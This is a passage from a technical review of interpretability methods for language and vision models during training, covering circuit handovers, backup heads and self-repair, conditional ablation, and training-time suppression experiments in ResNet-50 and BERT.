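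Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. It is still better evidence of a real handover than the earlier finding that the three leading heads changed in every run, because the third-ranked head may have so little influence that another can take its place with little effect. In Pythia 1B, the third-ranked head scored only 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end.

| Run | Leader at step 2,000 | Leader at the end |
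|---|---|---|
| Seed 5 | L20H15 (80.4%) | L20H15 (87.6%) |
| Seed 7 | L17H3 (68.6%) | L17H3 (50.9%) |
| Seed 8 | L22H7 (85.0%) | L16H13 (48.6%) |
| Seed 6 | L21H6 (42.1%) | L22H4 (56.2%) |

The histories vary widely across these four runs. A head with a strong early lead may keep its role, as in seed 5, or lose it, as in seed 8. Yao and colleagues found no predictable pattern and do not explain why particular heads take over.

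The number of neurons needed fell more consistently. All ten runs needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000. At the end, the eight runs without spikes in training loss needed between 6 and 58.

The other two runs, seeds 3 and 4, show a different way for components to stop being required. In seed 3, none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 were among the 30 in the final set. In seed 4, only 1 of 35 was among the final 255. Seed 3 kept its ability at agreement through the spike, but seed 4 lost much of it and then relearned it. If a researcher tracked seed 4's early neurons, their necessity would fall at the spike partly because the model had less ability to lose, and it could stay low after the model recovered because the new circuit used other neurons.

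Both runs are among the six in which the leading head changed. It also changed in four of the other eight runs. The leading head can therefore change without a loss spike, but spikes may make such changes more frequent.

### The indirect-object circuit after annealing

Li and Subramani found that the necessity of OLMo-2-1B's circuit for IOI, the task of naming the recipient, fell from 50–70% to 9–13% after the anneals. This drop is harder to explain, and they give no cause.

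They searched for the circuit again at each checkpoint. For each of 500 prompts, they took the top-ranked 30% of the model's 272 heads and MLP blocks (about 82 components), then kept those that appeared on at least 95% of the prompts. If the role had moved from one head to another, the search should have found the new head and the curve should have stayed high. A moving role can explain the fall only if the search missed the new head or if the new head differed from prompt to prompt.

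Some evidence suggests that the components did vary more between prompts. Li and Subramani also measured what share of each prompt's top 10% of components recurred on at least 95% of prompts. For IOI, this share was 19 to 26% during most of the main stage and 7% after the anneals. A circuit made only of recurring components would then leave out more of what the model uses on any one prompt, so removing it would do less damage. The link is indirect because this measure uses the top 10% of components, while the necessity figures use the top 30%.

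The random control might also explain the fall, because ablating random components can do a lot of damage in a model with so few components. After the anneals, a control matched to the 30% circuit reduced accuracy on CopyColors from 93–98% to 38–63%. If random ablations also became more damaging for IOI, that alone could have lowered the circuit's necessity.

A properly matched control may not be possible at this size. In a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, the top 30% of components for IOI included an average of 27 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. OLMo-2-1B has only 16 MLP blocks. If its circuits also included most of them, too few would remain for a matched control.

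The remaining explanations are also open. The anneals may have made the model more tolerant of zeroed components, or components outside the circuit may have become able to compensate for it. The circuit may also actually contribute less after annealing, in which case either the curated data or the falling learning rate could be responsible. The two anneals gave similar results, but both continued from the same main training run, so they are not independent evidence about the effects of annealing in general.

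Ablating Li and Subramani's last main-stage circuit, unchanged, in both annealed models would help separate these possibilities. If that ablation still did great damage, the low figures would probably be due to how the search selected the new circuit. If it did little damage and the control's effect was unchanged, the most likely explanations would be that the old circuit had stopped contributing or that other components could now compensate for its loss.

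### Heads that hand over only part of a role

*Start Making Sense(s)* found a handover in a much smaller model, Pythia 14M, when testing how well it distinguished the senses of an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, the paper measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun. People had rated how related the two meanings were, and the score was R², the share of the variation in those ratings that the distances explained.

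Two heads in layer 3 attended from the noun to the word before it. Disabling head 1 did more harm earlier in training, and disabling head 2 did more harm later. Disabling both reduced the score more consistently throughout training. The paper tentatively calls this "passing the baton".

Unlike the ablations discussed so far, its ablation set each head's query and key weights to zero, so the head's attention no longer depended on the words in the sentence, but the head still wrote to the residual stream. The result therefore shows that the model needed the heads to attend to the right place, but not what would happen without their output.

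The two heads also behaved differently. When the researchers inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mostly to "of". In the sentences used for the ablation, the informative word always came directly before the noun, so a head that only attended to the previous word could find it. Head 1 might have remained necessary for the longer phrases, but the paper had no human ratings to test this. The intact model also performed poorly on the task, with a final R² of 0.15, so small changes in the score are weak evidence.

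Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* studies function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples, such as giving the opposite of each word. Many of these heads behaved as induction heads earlier in training. A researcher who tested such a head only on copying random tokens could see its necessity fall to zero while the model came to depend on it for learning from examples. A claim that a component is no longer required should therefore always name the behaviour.

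### Checking a fall without a replacement value

One way to find out whether a fall comes from the choice of ablation is to use a measure that involves no replacement value. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, did this by making small random changes to one component's weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For changes of size r, the average effect is approximately

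K(r) ≈ A r²

where K is the difference between the old and new predictions, and A is large if the predictions depend closely on the component's exact weights. If zeroing a component did less damage at a later checkpoint but A stayed the same, it would be worth checking whether the model had only become more tolerant of zeros.

They calculated A for all 144 heads and MLP blocks of Pythia 1B at all 154 checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order, which the final model did 59.5% of the time. Changes in A between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in the components' causal effects (median partial rank correlation 0.51). The relationship held on a second set of inputs.

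Much of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model, so A is weak evidence of how any one component developed. Ji and colleagues also counted how many independent changes to a component's weights affected the predictions. That count was more specific to individual components, but it didn't track the growth of a component already in the circuit. For now, a second type of ablation is the more practical way to check a falling curve.

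## Telling a backed-up component from one no longer used

Suppose that heads A and B can each carry out a behaviour alone. Ablating A then gives the same null result as it would if A had stopped working long ago. To separate the two cases, a researcher can measure A's effect with B already removed:

conditional effect of A = S(without B) − S(without A and B)

where S is the model's score. These invented accuracies show one early checkpoint and two possible late ones:

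| Checkpoint | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Effect of A | Conditional effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: only A works | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 80 points |
| Late: both work | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0 points | 80 points |
| Late: only B works | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0 points |

A's necessity curve falls from 80 points to zero in both late models. The conditional effect stays at 80 points if A still works and falls to zero if it doesn't. Ablating B alone would also distinguish the two models here, but it wouldn't if a third head could replace B.

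A large conditional effect shows that A can support the behaviour when B is missing. In the intact model, though, B might support the behaviour without A, which would make A a backup that contributes only once B is gone. Checking this requires measuring A's contribution in the intact model, which is D in the earlier formula N = D − R.

The difference between A's conditional and ordinary effects also measures how the two heads interact. It equals the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects, so it is positive when the heads are redundant and negative when one feeds the other.

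### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two marksmen fire at once and either shot alone would have killed the victim. If a shot counts as a cause only when the victim would have survived without it, neither shot caused the death. Ablating components one at a time applies the same test. In a related case, called pre-emption, the second marksman fires only if the first misses. If the first shot hits, it is clearly the cause, but the victim would still have died without it.

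If two heads both write the right answer, their contributions add up in the logit difference, so removing one lowers the logit difference even when accuracy stays the same. If the second head contributes only when the first is missing, it can keep both accuracy and the logit difference unchanged, so the choice of score matters less.

Suppose the right answer's margin is a + b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of heads A, B and C. A outputs 1, B outputs max(0, 1 − a), and C always outputs 0. In the intact model, B and C both output 0, a small change to either output would change the margin by the same amount, and ablating either head has no effect. If A is ablated, B outputs 1 and the margin stays at 1. Ablating B as well reduces the margin to 0, while ablating C instead still has no effect.

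Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that any score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone in the intact model fails in such cases. The necessity curve of a perfectly dormant backup would stay at zero throughout training, so it could not show when the backup formed.

### How models make up for a missing head

Self-repair is a change in the rest of the model that makes up for part of what an ablation removed. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, after ablating whole layers on a set of factual statements. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, including 1 million tokens of Pythia's training data.

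They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda measured this on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

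Some of this repair needs no backup component. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and layer normalisation then strengthens everything that remains, as in the earlier example of two vectors. When the stream's size goes from S to S′,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

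The formula also shows how this kind of repair could grow during training. With a logit of 5 and the same ratio, the same ablation would lower the logit by 0.41. A head's measured necessity could therefore halve as the logits grew from 5 to 15, even if no backup had formed. The same holds for logit differences, since rescaling multiplies both logits by the same factor.

In a second mechanism, later components partly cancel earlier ones. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the second then has nothing to cancel. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

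They also remark that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to show self-repair. If so, the components that training studies most often follow are among the least affected. But they describe this observation as anecdotal, so relying on it to interpret a falling curve would be risky.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small's circuit for IOI, the task of naming the recipient. Three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

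To test whether they could find these backups automatically, Gong and colleagues ablated each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed. They ranked the heads by how much their effect grew:

growth = (size of effect with the name movers removed) − (size of effect in the intact model)

The size of an effect is how much the ablation changes the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, so measuring it doesn't require the right answer. Each ranking's score is its AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random ranking scores 0.5.

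| How the heads were ranked | AUC for the eight known backups |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing other sets of three heads | 0.40 |

The second row is lower than the third because a head that matters in both conditions also has a large effect after the name movers are removed. For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's output. Removing those sets did not expose the backups, so the high score depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model.

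An AUC of 0.941 still leaves mistakes near the top of the list, because only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.557. The comparison also favours conditional methods, since researchers originally identified these backups by removing the name movers and seeing what changed.

A freezing test does not rely on those labels. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not respond to the removal. Freezing these heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight heads, whose results varied a lot. The selected heads' response therefore sustained the behaviour.

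The method has less support outside this circuit. In eleven of twelve tests across four groups of heads, growth agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is good enough to suggest candidates for a joint ablation, but not to replace the ablation itself.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is mostly a change in an opposing effect that was already present. On their view, a component that seems to compensate for an ablated one was already opposing it, and the ablation only reduces that opposition.

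To test this, they varied the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. They took pairs of prompts with opposite answers and a component whose activation differs between them. If the activation is a(x) on the current prompt and a(x′) on its partner, let m be the midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the activation to v gives the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The imagined agreement head from earlier sections writes 6 for a plural subject and 2 for a singular one, so a dose of 0 is the midpoint, 4.

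| Ablation | Value written | Dose, plural prompt | Dose, singular prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite counterfactual | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on plural prompts and doubles it on singular ones, which is why it gave margins of −1 and 7 in the earlier example.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component r supports the right answer at each dose. They replaced r's activation with its value on the partner prompt, in the same altered model, and recorded how far the right answer's margin fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, this contribution was close to a straight line:

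E(λ) = own + γλ

In the intact model, r contributes own + γ, and when the signal is neutral, it contributes own. If γ is negative, weakening the signal raises r's contribution, and r is called a counterweight. If γ is positive, r passes the signal on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 also predicted the results at −½ and +½ well. But the researchers chose these components for writing words related to truth or falsity, so they are not a random sample. The extra doses lay between the fitted ones, so they confirm that the response is smooth, but other smooth curves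 might also fit.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This may be because the interventions differed. A swap replaces one normal activation with another, so it need not shrink the residual stream the way a deletion often does.

### How far the two accounts conflict

A component can be a backup even if its output follows a straight line. In the overdetermination example, head B writes 1 − *a* as *a* goes from 0 to 1, a straight line with a negative slope, and B keeps the behaviour going when A is gone. The test is whether the component supports the right answer once the signal is missing, which depends on *own* and not on γ.

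The invented margins below compare a backup with a pure counterweight. Head A contributes 2 and the rest of the model contributes 3. The backup adds 2 only when A is missing, while the counterweight subtracts 1.4 only when A is present.

| | B is a backup | B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact margin | 5 | 3.6 |
| Margin without A | 5 | 3 |
| Margin without B | 5 | 5 |
| Margin without both | 3 | 3 |
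| Effect of A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Effect of A with B removed | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of B | 0 | −1.4 |
| Effect of B with A removed | 2 | 0 |

A's conditional effect is 2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. B's conditional effect can, because the backup becomes helpful when A is removed, while the counterweight stops having an effect. The growth score of Gong and colleagues would also separate the two, because the size of the backup's effect increases and that of the counterweight's decreases.

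A's necessity can fall during training even when A contributes as much as before and no other head can do its job. For example, if a counterweight grew from 0 to −1.4, A's necessity would fall from 2 to 0.6 while its contribution stayed at 2.

The two accounts overlap on the GPT-2 small circuit. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two of the name movers and examined the ten heads of the known circuit in later layers. Seven of the ten fitted the straight line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far was −0.886, for head 7 in layer 10, which lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, so the largest response to this intervention was a reduction in suppression. The ten heads include seven backups, whose slopes add up to only −0.32, and two of those backups had no measurable slope.

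This doesn't contradict the finding that the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11 logits, because that experiment deleted all three name movers. A dose can describe any replacement value for a single neuron, because its activation is one number. But a head writes a vector, and zero or the mean will generally not lie on the line between its outputs on two prompts. A later head might respond when the name movers' whole output is removed, but not when it is swapped from one name to the other.

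The accounts conflict over whether backups are dormant. Ahmad and colleagues maintain that nothing switches on, since the coupling exists before any ablation. The eight documented backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, which partly supports this view. The freezing test can't settle the question, because holding a head at its intact output prevents both a new contribution and the weakening of an existing opposition. It would be more informative to measure a backup's contribution while reducing the deleted head's output in steps from full to none. A dormant backup's contribution should stay near zero until that output is weak, whereas a counterweight's should change steadily.

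### Whether backups grow during training

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* provides the most detailed pretraining evidence here. It trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories and on recalling a code word given earlier in the text. In one training run, four first-layer heads did most of the recall. The paper ablated them as a group at three checkpoints, but individually only at step 4,000.

| Heads removed | Step 800 | Step 4,000 | Step 10,000 |
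|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 84.3% | 99.5% |
| Head 3 | – | 83.1% | – |
| Head 6 | – | 80.7% | – |
| Head 14 | – | 77.2% | – |
| Head 15 | – | 59.6% | – |
| All four | 39.6% | 15.1% | 17.3% |

At step 4,000, the accuracy drops from removing each head separately add up to 37 points, while removing the heads together lowers accuracy by 69. The paper describes this as redundancy, but accuracy can show the same pattern without redundancy. If the right answer's logit margin averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and each of four heads always adds 1 to it, removing one head lowers accuracy by about 2 points and removing all four lowers it by 84, even though no head compensates for another. Measuring the same ablations by logit difference would show whether the heads compensate for one another.

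The table also can't show whether redundancy grew, because that would require single ablations at more than one checkpoint. If anything, the group results suggest that other heads in the layer provided less backup later in training. At step 800, removing the four heads left 39.6% accuracy, and removing all 16 first-layer heads left 13.5%. At step 4,000, the same ablations left 15.1% and 12.9%, so the other 12 heads contributed little once the four were gone. But the paper's text gives an accuracy of about 50% at step 800, not 98.2%, which makes the early comparison less reliable.

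Fine-tuning provides more direct evidence that self-repair grows. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on 6,360 IOI sentences and tracked self-repair for one of its main name movers. Self-repair rose linearly until its trend changed abruptly. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the rise, but say this needs further investigation.

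There are at least two other explanations. First, the model's average logit difference rose from 3.55 before fine-tuning to 26.83 after 100 epochs. If every contribution had grown in proportion, self-repair measured in logits would have risen more than sevenfold while making up for the same fraction of each head's contribution. Second, the heads that suppress the right name also grew stronger, so their opposition could have fallen further when the name mover was removed. Reporting self-repair as a fraction of the head's direct effect would help test the first explanation, and measuring the backups' effects separately would help test the second.

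Chhabra and colleagues also found that a backup can change roles. Head 10 in layer 10 was a backup in the original model, but after three epochs of fine-tuning it behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. A necessity curve might place this head's onset during fine-tuning, even though it could already act as a name mover when other heads were removed.

This evidence doesn't establish that backups become more common during pretraining. Rushing and Nanda measured finished models, as did Gong and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues found similar responses in versions of their four models from before instruction tuning, so those responses probably arose in pretraining, but they didn't examine earlier checkpoints. Repeating Rushing and Nanda's measurements on Pythia's public checkpoints would be a straightforward way to learn more.

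### An order of tests

When a component c has a falling curve, a few tests that need little compute can rule out most explanations before any large search. The compute figures below are for a model with 144 heads whose single ablations the researcher has already measured. One pass means running the model once over the test prompts.

| Test | Passes per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Measure c's direct contribution in the intact model | 1 |
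| Remove the components that now do c's job, with and without c | 2 |
| Remove c together with each other head in turn | 143 |
| Remove c and hold a suspected partner at its intact output | 1 per partner |
| Repeat the second test with random components in place of c | 1 per draw |

The direct contribution is the first thing to check because measuring it takes almost no compute. If c still contributes as much as before, it hasn't stopped working, and either a backup or a counterweight is probably hiding its effect. A small direct contribution is less informative, because a component such as a previous-token head works mainly through other heads and may never have affected the logits directly.

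The second test measures c's conditional effect. It should remove all of c's likely replacements together, because if either of two components can replace c, removing only one of them won't reveal c's effect. But it should leave in place any components whose output c needs. For example, induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, so removing the previous-token heads along with the late induction heads would make any remaining induction head look useless.

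Sometimes the first half of this test is enough. In Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed the three final induction heads, and accuracy on repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to 0.25%. The early induction heads that had turned into attention sinks were still in place, so removing them too could have lowered accuracy by at most another 0.25 points. They were not a working backup for this task, though measuring logit difference might still reveal a weak contribution.

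If c does have a conditional effect, the next step is a pairwise search for the component responsible. Removing c together with each other head in turn takes 143 passes, compared with 10,296 for every possible pair of heads. The search can miss backups when c has several, so the candidates should also include any head whose necessity rose as c's fell. For each candidate, the sign of its effect with c removed shows whether it supports the behaviour, and the freezing test shows how much its response makes up for the loss of c.

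Holding the layer-normalisation scale at its value in the intact model during these ablations shows how much of the repair comes from rescaling. Rushing and Nanda recommend either doing this or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the scale most.

With 20 random draws, the sequence takes about 170 passes. Running it before the fall, at the peak, after the fall and at the end of training would take about 680 passes, compared with 2,880 for ablating every head individually at 20 checkpoints. If the test finds a conditional effect of c at the peak but none after the fall, the researcher can reasonably report that c is no longer used for this behaviour, naming the components that the test removed, since a backup outside that set could still be hiding c's effect.

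## Required for running the behaviour or for learning it

To find out whether a component was required for learning, researchers need a second training run in which they stop it from forming or acting. This is training-time suppression. If S(T) is the final score of an ordinary run, and S_sup(T) is the final score of an otherwise identical run with component c suppressed, the learning effect of c is

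L(c) = S(T) − S_sup(T)

Suppose the ordinary model gets 90% of test items right, and still gets 90% right when a researcher ablates c in the final checkpoint. If the suppressed run reaches only 60%, c has a necessity of zero at the end of training but a learning effect of 30 points.

The meaning of L depends on what the researcher suppresses and for how long. If one head is disabled, other heads can still learn the same job, whereas a penalty on an attention pattern applies to every head that produces it. If the suppression lasts until the end of training, the final model also has to run without c, so L combines c's contributions to learning and to running the behaviour. Lifting the suppression partway through training, or starting it late, can separate the two.

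### What a series of frozen checkpoints misses

Ablating a component at many checkpoints gives causal evidence about each checkpoint. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, point out that this is still only correlational evidence about learning, because the component's growth may or may not influence how the rest of the network learns. They illustrate the problem with a toy model that learns three vectors whose product has to match a target. With single numbers in place of vectors, and a target of 1, the loss is

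½(1 − abc)²

and gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Each number grows slowly because the other two are small, so the loss stays on a plateau until they have grown enough to speed one another up, and then it drops abruptly. If the researcher instead fixes b and c at 1 from the first step, a starts to grow at a rate of 0.9, about 90 times faster, and the loss falls smoothly.

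Setting b and c to 1 only at test time, in each checkpoint of an ordinary run, gives a different result. The curve still shows a plateau and a jump, because a grew slowly during training while b and c were small. A researcher might conclude that a is hard to learn, when the other two numbers slowed its growth.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, raise a second problem. A structure may develop early and stop being useful, but remain so entangled with later computations that suddenly removing it harms the network's performance. Ablation would then make the structure look necessary, although a network trained without it might have done just as well.

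Researchers have four main ways to intervene during training:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the training loss | Adds a cost whenever a pattern appears | Whether the model can learn without the pattern |
| Clamping | Overwrites chosen activations at every training step | Whether one part holds up the learning of the others |
| Changed architecture | Makes a mechanism easier or harder to build | Whether the behaviour arrives when the mechanism does |
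| Changed data | Adds or removes examples that exercise a mechanism | Whether more of the mechanism brings more of the behaviour |

### Class-selective neurons in an image classifier

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, applied both ablation and suppression to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that they trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They studied neurons that respond much more strongly to one category than to the rest. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their measure is

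selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average response to its favourite category and μ_rest is its average response to the others. A neuron with averages of 6 and 2 scores 0.5.

Earlier studies had removed such neurons from the early and middle layers of trained networks with little harm, which raised the question of why networks develop them. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in these layers rises sharply in the first epoch and then mostly subsides over the next few, while it stays high in the last block of layers.

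The ablation test measured how fast accuracy fell as more and more neurons in a block of layers were zeroed, starting with the most selective. It was repeated at successive epochs in ten networks. In two of the three early and middle blocks, removing selective neurons clearly did more damage in the first epochs than later. Removing neurons in random order did about the same damage throughout.

However, at every epoch, removing neurons in random order did more damage than removing selective ones. The selective neurons mattered more early in training than late, but never more than ordinary neurons in the same layers. The onset rule described earlier subtracts the effect of random controls, so the selective neurons would have no onset under it.

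For the suppression test, Ranadive and colleagues added 20 times the average selectivity of these blocks to the training loss:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, without a break | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Close to normal |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but normal by epoch 20 |

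The second row shows that the network does not need most of this selectivity after the first epoch. The penalty did lasting harm only when it also covered that epoch, so Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training.

The third row shows that conclusion is too strong. A network that missed the early rise in selectivity still caught up once the penalty was lifted. The harm lasted only when the penalty started early and stayed on. Perhaps the network formed selective neurons after the penalty was lifted. Measuring selectivity at that stage would test this.

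### Whether the penalty did the harm in another way

The main objection to suppression experiments is that the penalty changes every weight update from the first step of training. The resulting network therefore differs from one trained without it in much more than selectivity, and any of those differences could have lowered its accuracy.

The penalty is large enough to make this a serious concern. A network that gives all 1,000 categories equal probability has a classification loss of ln 1000, or 6.9. If average selectivity is 0.3, roughly where these layers settle in ordinary training, the penalty adds 6 to the loss. At the start of training, removing selectivity can therefore lower the total loss almost as much as learning to classify. Ranadive and colleagues also found that the penalised networks predicted a few categories far too often in the first epochs, which suggests that the penalty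 disturbed training more broadly.

The controls only partly answer the objection. The comparison of starting times rules out the total length of the penalty as the cause, because starting at epoch 0 instead of epoch 1 adds only one epoch. But the first epoch may be a time when any strong disturbance does harm. Weaker penalties did less damage, and one-twentieth of the full strength had almost no effect, but a general disturbance would also do less damage if it were weaker.

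They also tried rewarding selectivity during the first epochs, which also harmed the network. They take this as a sign that ordinary training produces about the right amount of selectivity. We would also expect this result if any strong extra term in the loss harmed early training.

A better control would be a sham penalty with the same strength and schedule that acts on an unrelated property, such as the average size of the activations. This is the training-time equivalent of ablating random components. If the sham did as much harm, we could conclude little about selectivity from the result.

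### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues come closer to such a control in their study of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. During ordinary training, some of its heads start attending to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This happens abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards the model improves on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%.

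To test whether the attention pattern matters for learning grammar, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

For each pair of related words, the term uses the highest attention weight from any head, so the pattern still counts if it moves to another head. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. Three models were trained under each condition.

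| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Two comparisons in this table suggest that suppression harmed grammar beyond making the models worse in general. At step 300,000 the suppressed models had almost the same loss as the ordinary models at step 100,000, but their BLiMP score was 12 points lower. The models with the pattern encouraged had a higher loss than the suppressed ones but did as well on grammar as the ordinary models. Only suppression harmed grammar in BERT, whereas in ResNet-50 pushing selectivity in either direction did harm. With three models per condition and standard errors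 of up to 5 points, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could affect some other factor, but reply that it targets syntactic attention closely. They also observe that when they shifted the pattern's appearance in training, the improvement in grammar still came after it. This makes a coincidence in timing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that the penalty delays along with the pattern and the improvement. They accept that the real cause may be a structure closely associated with the pattern they measured.

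One candidate is attention to nearby words. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, so the penalty also discourages this attention, and the suppressed models did attend less to the nearest words. A sham penalty could test this if applied to pairs of words that are equally far apart but not grammatically related.

### When the suppression ends

Chen and colleagues also lifted the penalty at different steps. With the pattern suppressed, the loss had a separate early drop around step 6,000. They attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant context, because the suppressed models first improved at predicting words from long stretches of text.

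Lifting the penalty well before this drop let the syntactic pattern appear, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models on every measure. When the penalty stayed on longer, syntactic attention never rose abruptly, but the damage to the other measures was limited. The models had different amounts of time to recover by step 100,000, so Chen and colleagues also tested each one exactly 50,000 steps after lifting its penalty and found the same pattern of results.

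The models released late are a problem for the claim that BERT needs this pattern to learn grammar, because they never showed the usual rise in syntactic attention but lost much less than the models released in the middle of the early drop. Chen and colleagues concede that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities that normally depend on the pattern. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a model learns grammar poorly if it can never use this kind of attention during training.

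The slight advantage from suppressing the pattern for only 3,000 steps had also disappeared by step 300,000. A single comparison early in training would have made a temporary difference in learning speed look like a lasting difference in what the models could learn.

### Specialised heads and human reading times

Suppression can also reveal an influence that single-head ablation misses. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, by Aoyama and Wilcox, examines how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. The fit improves early in training and then often declines, even as the model keeps getting better at predicting text. The decline tends to begin when induction heads and syntactic attention appear.

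To test whether these heads cause the poor fit, Aoyama and Wilcox first ablated the heads of five small models one at a time, at five checkpoints each, and checked whether removing the more specialised heads improved the fit more. The clearest case was Pythia 70M after 2 billion tokens, where a head's induction score correlated at 0.7 with the improvement on one set of reading times. But the direction of the correlation differed between the Pythia and GPT-2 models, and more than half of the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation. The paper reports that none of the correlations survived correction for multiple tests. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.7 across Pythia 70M's 48 heads would survive, so the inconsistent direction is the better reason for doubt.

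They then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with penalties on either syntactic attention or the copying pattern of induction heads. Suppressing syntactic attention improved the models' fit to all four sets of reading times at the end of training. On one set, the fit levelled off instead of declining under the weaker penalty, and kept improving under the stronger one. Suppressing copying gave mixed results, and on one set it made the fit worse at both penalty strengths.

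Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that forming these heads changes what the model learns afterwards, so removing the heads later doesn't undo the change. A simpler explanation is that the penalty slowed learning and left the models less trained. Once the decline has begun, less-trained models fit human reading better. Comparing penalised and ordinary models at equal loss would help separate the two explanations.

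### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

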